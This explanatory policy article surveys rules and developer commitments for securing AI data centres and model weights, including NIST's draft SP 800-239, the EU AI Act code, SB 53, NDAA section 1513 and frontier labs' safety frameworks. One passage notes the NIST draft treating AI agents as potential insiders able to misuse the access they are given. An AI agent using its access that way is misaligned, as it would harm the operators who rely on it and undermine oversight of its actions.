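The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is an early step towards them and divides a facility into four zones. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September.

The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems for access, management, computation and storage. It leaves to a related initiative the perimeter, the building, the operational technology that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which together include nearly everything that would stop a burglar or a saboteur.

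Within the computing environment, Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuously checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They also recommend confidential computing, extensive monitoring, and human approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service. They class AI agents as possible insiders because agents can act on their own with the access their operators give them. But the recommendations are general, and nobody can yet certify a facility against them. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data-centre security lacks established standards.

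NIST doesn't appear to have published a revised draft, or any guidance from the initiative on buildings and staff. But NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the programme for a workshop held days before the draft came out, lists facility construction, operational technology, and physical and personnel security among the topics.

Operators can use more general guidance in the meantime. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision announced in September, covers building automation and electronic door systems in any industry. The NSA followed with advice on applying continuous checks to OT, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, but the advice is mainly for national-security and defence systems. Both would help someone secure a chiller, but neither addresses the particular demands of a training cluster.

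NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies but often becomes compulsory in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that government contracts already require companies to follow other NIST publications. Contracts could also require companies to follow SP 800-239 once it is finished.

### Must a developer protect its model, or only publish a policy?

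A law can require a developer to protect its model or to disclose publicly how it does so. Disclosure may embarrass a careless company into improving its security, but a company can comply by honestly describing weak security.

| Rule | Must the developer protect the model? | What it covers physically | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | The model's physical infrastructure, including entry to data centres | Enforceable since August 2026 |
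| California's SB 53 | Only as far as its own published policy promises | Nothing specific | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California in its final form | Nothing specific | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Yes, for systems the Pentagon acquires | Physical security standards, still to be written | Law since December 2025 |
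| UK critical-infrastructure status | No | Government support for data centres | Since September 2024 |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice explains how to comply. Its signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure", as artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts physical security and insider risks among the code's significant requirements.

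Under an appendix to the code, developers should keep a register of every device and place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents without power. They should let only the necessary staff into data centres, regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices, and run background checks on people who could read or change the weights. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

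The appendix also says that encryption keys should be stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. This offers little protection if a thief takes the whole server, because the keys are inside it.

How strong the protection must be depends largely on the developer, which must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't explicitly require it to name states, though a developer of a very capable model would find it hard to justify leaving them out. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

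Signing the Code of Practice is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, while Meta refused. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

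California's SB 53 applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train very large models. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework and update it at least once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

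Because the law requires developers to "implement" their frameworks, the state can fine a developer that promises armed guards and doesn't hire them up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is about an eighth of the parts price of one Vera Rubin rack. The law sets no minimum for security, so a developer that promises no guards doesn't violate it by having none. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give the aim as "to create more transparency".

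Developers may also redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is reasonable, but it means the public can't judge the most important parts. Developers must keep the redacted information for five years, so investigators could ask for it after a theft.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Developers would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it secretly, without injuring anyone.

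The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, was stronger than California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praises the act for requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, which would give the state recourse against a company that failed to provide them. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules and was describing the bill before its final amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it much closer to California's law.

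U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The framework explicitly covers model weights, training methods and data, and must address insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), in *CMMC for AI?*, call the law "an important first". A neighbouring section covers AI systems the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

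Under section 1513, security has to be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, it should resemble the protection of the government's own national security systems, which could make section 1513 the most demanding rule on the list. But the department also has to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. The law set a June 2026 deadline for a progress report to Congress but none for the framework itself, and the department doesn't appear to have published a framework yet.

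Contractors will have to follow the framework once the department writes it into its purchasing rules, but it will cover only systems the department acquires. The rules could therefore require a developer to guard the model it sells to the Pentagon but not the next, better model it is still training.

A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), contractors would have to tell the Department of Defense how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and confirm the information every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The department would learn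 much more about its suppliers' security, but the bill wouldn't require any particular level of protection.

Congress could also act through the 2027 defence act. A House subcommittee's text, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House has passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports, but these would not improve the security of buildings in the US.

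The UK declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The status gives operators closer contact with the security services and help in an emergency, but places no duties on them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators to manage their security risks and report serious incidents to a regulator. It would apply to data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any site used for large-scale AI training would exceed both thresholds.

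The US has also treated data centres as critical infrastructure, but without separate cybersecurity requirements for AI sites, according to New America. An AI training campus therefore has much the same status as any other data centre.

### What developers promise

The laws leave much to developers, so their own policies matter a great deal. The three best-known policies differ in how clearly they specify which attackers the developer expects to stop.

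| Policy | Physical measures | Attackers it doesn't claim to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and security reports | Physical login keys, equivalent controls at partners' sites, and a new goal for its own data centres | Sophisticated insiders, and states that specifically target the company |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Physical and datacenter security" as one of several layers, without details | Doesn't say |
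| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | None of its own; it refers to RAND's levels | Depends on the level: at SL2, crime syndicates, insiders and states |

Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers its policy does not cover. Its ASL-3 standard, introduced in 2025, aims to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. Among state programmes, it aims to stop only those that attack many targets at once with common techniques. The standard therefore covers a burglar working for a rival company but not a technician recruited by an intelligence agency. This distinction is hard to apply, because a bribed technician may not know who is paying.

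Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plans for stronger security, including the goal for its data centres, are now in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets, which it can change.

OpenAI's framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, and it lists physical security alongside measures such as encryption and separated networks. It doesn't specify how many guards a site needs or whether OpenAI expects its security to stop attackers working for a state, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

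Google DeepMind's framework bases the recommended security on what a model can do. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Anyone can look up RAND's lists, which include physical measures, but "roughly in line" leaves room for exceptions. Google DeepMind also argues in the framework that one company's precautions do little for society if its competitors don't take them too. This is true of dangers that any stolen model could cause, but a company that waits for the others still risks having its own model stolen.

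Outsiders have only partly checked developers' physical security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, and OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits. These audits cover company systems and products in general. No developer appears to have published the result of an independent attempt to physically reach its weights, or an outside assessment of whether it meets one of RAND's levels. Anthropic's risk reports contain redacted caveats, so a published list of controls proves little by itself.

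A developer could reveal more about its physical security without helping an intruder. It could publish who tested the site, when, with what resources and inside help, and whether the testers reached a machine with model weights on it. It could keep their route secret until it had fixed the weakness.

### Who is responsible in a rented building?

Most developers rent at least some of their computing, so another company's guards and technicians protect their models. How the two companies divide this work depends on what the developer rents.

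| Task | Developer's own site | Rented space (colocation) | Rented cloud servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, guards and outer doors | Developer | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Power and cooling | Developer | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Access to the racks | Developer | Developer, with the landlord's help | Cloud company |
| Repair and disposal of servers | Developer | Developer | Cloud company |
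| Deciding who may decrypt the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the building from harmful software that either of them might bring in. Customers can also threaten each other. If an operator doesn't clear a GPU's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of someone else's data. A hostile customer could also try to disrupt its neighbours by overloading the shared power or cooling. Wiley notes that the draft calls security a shared responsibility but emphasises the operator's duties more in its specific measures.

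A developer that uses a cloud company can have that company's controls left out of the examination for its SOC 2 report. This is the usual method, because the cloud company has its own auditor and report. A customer who reads only the developer's report may therefore learn nothing about the guards at the data centre.

In its report, the cloud company assumes that customers do some things themselves, such as removing former employees from access lists. Someone has to compare both reports, including those assumptions, to see whether the controls fit together. If the developer's model runs in three clouds, there are three more reports to read.

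The EU's AI Act and SB 53 place their duties on the developer, even if it rents its data centres. A developer that puts its weights in a badly guarded colocation site is therefore still responsible for choosing that site. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires companies that sell data-centre services to protect their systems and the physical environment of those systems. It doesn't count a company's private data centre as such a service, so those rules may no longer apply when a developer moves from a rented hall to its own campus.

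Section 1513 covers companies that develop, store or host an AI system under an agreement with the Defense Department. A cloud company with its own Pentagon contract would clearly be covered. A landlord that deals only with the developer might not be, unless its lease with the developer includes the requirements.

Much therefore depends on the contract. A developer with valuable weights would want the right to inspect the site, a say in which technicians may open its servers, proof that failed drives were destroyed, and prompt notice of any break-in. Large customers can probably negotiate these terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract.

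Standard cloud contracts also tend to limit compensation to about a year's fees. If a developer paid $10 million a year for servers and one of the cloud company's technicians stole a model worth $100 million, the developer could recover at most about a tenth of its loss. The cloud company would have much less to lose than its customer, even though it chose and supervised the technician.
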